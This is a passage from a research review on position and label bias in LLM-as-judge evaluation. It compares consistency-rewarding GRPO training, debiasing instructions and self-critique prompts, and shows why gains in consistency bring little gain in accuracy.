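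PA-GRPO puts both coupled orders of a pair into one group, and the judge writes eight responses to each order. A response earns +1 if it picks the answer people preferred and −1 if it doesn't. It also earns +1 if it picks the same content as a matching response to the other order, and −1 if it doesn't. Length and format also earn small rewards.

If a judge always writes "A" on a pair whose better answer comes first in the original prompt, all eight of its responses to that prompt are right and all eight to the swapped prompt are wrong. Ordinary GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, which all have the same score, so the judge learns nothing. PA-GRPO compares the responses to both prompts as one group. The original responses score $1 - 1 = 0$ and the swapped ones score $-1 - 1 = -2$. The swapped responses are below the group's average of −1, so training discourages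 the judge from writing "A" in the swapped prompt.

PA-GRPO also rewards a judge for settling on one answer even when that answer is wrong. A judge that picks the better answer in both orders scores 2 each time, and one that picks the worse answer in both orders scores $-1 + 1 = 0$. That is still higher than the average of −1 for a judge that always writes "A" and is right half the time.

#### Before and after training

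The main results compare an untrained judge that answers directly with a trained judge that reasons first, so they don't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B reasons before its verdict both before and after training.

| Benchmark | Consistency: before | Consistency: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 68.2% | 88.0% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
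| JudgeBench | 48.5% | 58.3% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| PreferenceBench | 61.3% | 87.2% | 70.3% | 86.2% |
| RewardBench | 76.2% | 82.7% | 67.5% | 71.0% |

Both measures improved on every benchmark. When the judge answered directly, training raised accuracy on MT-Bench even more, from 59.6% to 75.1%.

Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from the judge learning to write readable verdicts, which the format reward encourages. The untrained judge's reported accuracy on MT-Bench is lower than its other scores imply. If unreadable replies explain the difference, the gain from better judging is closer to four points than nine. The 18-point gain on JudgeBench is also uncertain because of the doubtful figures noted earlier.

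Ordinary GRPO, with the same training budget but no reward for consistency, achieved much of the improvement. On MT-Bench it reached 80.6% consistency and 75.7% accuracy, 7.4 and 1.9 points below PA-GRPO. Training a judge to pick better answers thus also makes it more consistent.

After training, this judge still changed some verdicts when only the letters changed. PA-GRPO also requires a set of pairs with known preferences and access to the model's weights, so evaluators can't use it on most commercial judges.

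### Telling the judge to ignore labels

An instruction is the easiest correction to try, but the evidence that it works is poor. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly, RStd rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC-Challenge.

Li, Chu and colleagues gave judges a more explicit instruction that covered order and length and told them not to "favor certain tokens of the option". Average RStd fell slightly for four of the six judges and rose for two. Accuracy fell for five of the six, including a drop from 69.8% to 66.7% for Qwen-14B. Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the three benchmarks, also fell for five judges.

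Zheng, Yuan and colleagues instructed their trained judge to remain unbiased about both order and labels. RStd rose from 1.9 to 2.5 points on MT-Bench and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 on RewardBench. However, the judge already had little bias left for an instruction to remove.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 500 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They either warned the judge about position bias in advance or had it criticise its first verdict for position bias and then reconsider. They changed the order of the candidates but did not change the labels separately. The table shows consistency.

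| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

The warning helped two judges and hurt one. Self-critique also helped two, but hurt a different one. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise. When Yin and colleagues repeated the self-critique on Claude Opus 4.6 for other experiments, its consistency was 91.2% in one and 92.6% in another. The gain of about four points from self-critique over the standard prompt looks real, but the loss of 1.8 points after the warning may be noise.

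For Claude Opus 4.6, a critique that referred to "any systematic bias" without mentioning position worked just as well, with a consistency of 93.2%. The benefit may therefore come from reconsidering the comparison rather than from being told about position bias.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that instructing a judge to ignore cues such as source labels and citation formatting can reduce bias while making the judge worse at distinguishing between answers. A judge that called every pair a tie would show no label effect, but its verdicts would be useless. They therefore recommend reporting any increase in ties and any loss in the judge's ability to distinguish between answers alongside the reduction in bias.

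### Are consistent verdicts more accurate?

Consistency can rise with little gain in accuracy. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer in both orders on 76.9% of pairs with ordinary GRPO and 82.7% with PA-GRPO. Pairs it got right both times accounted for only 0.8 points of this 5.8-point difference, and pairs on which it chose the worse answer both times accounted for the other 5.0 points.

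Reported accuracy was almost identical, at 70.9% and 71.0%. The figure for ordinary GRPO is about two points lower than its other scores imply, so PA-GRPO may have been slightly less accurate on this benchmark.

Ok and colleagues found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions with at least three options. They compared PriDe with a method that runs each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option and picks the option with the largest product. The table shows averages over many combinations of model and benchmark. A rank reversal occurs when changing the order of the options changes which of two models is more accurate.

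| | No correction | PriDe | Combining an order with its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between best and worst letter for the correct answer | 16.7 points | 9.6 points | 8.2 points |
| Pairs of models with a rank reversal | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy | | +0.5 points | +2.8 points |
| Change in questions with the same wrong answer every time | | +0.3 points | +6.2 points |

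Both corrections roughly halved the accuracy gap. PriDe hardly changed how often answers depended on the order. Combining two orders made answers much more consistent, but the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer rose by more than twice as much as accuracy did. For about nine in ten of the newly consistent wrong answers, the model had already chosen that option most often, and combining the orders removed the occasional correct answer.

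With two candidates, the coupled swap includes both possible orders, so combining their verdicts gives the same result for each pair whichever order the evaluator started with. Because the combined verdict is perfectly consistent by construction, it can be evaluated only by its accuracy.

#### Why accuracy improves so little

Removing a preference for "A" corrects some verdicts where the better answer was labeled "B", but it also reverses some correct verdicts that depended on the preference. Suppose a judge is right on 79% of pairs when the better answer is "A" and 58% when it is "B", for an overall accuracy of about 68.4%. If its assessments of the answers are normally distributed, removing the preference completely would close the 21-point gap but raise overall accuracy only to about 69.1%.

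This makes a gain in accuracy hard to verify. A 1.9-point improvement, like ChatGPT's on RewardBench, means about four more correct verdicts in 200 pairs, which could easily be chance. The imbalance between the two letters is easier to detect. ChatGPT's uncorrected RStd implies a gap of at least 24 points between them, more than three times the standard error with 100 labelled pairs for each letter.

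Xu and colleagues recommend using a few trusted verdicts to check whether a correction is valid for each judge and task. They studied preferences for how an answer is presented, but the advice also applies to label bias. A few hundred human verdicts are enough to show whether a correction has removed a large preference for one letter. Showing that it has also made the judge one or two points more accurate would take thousands.
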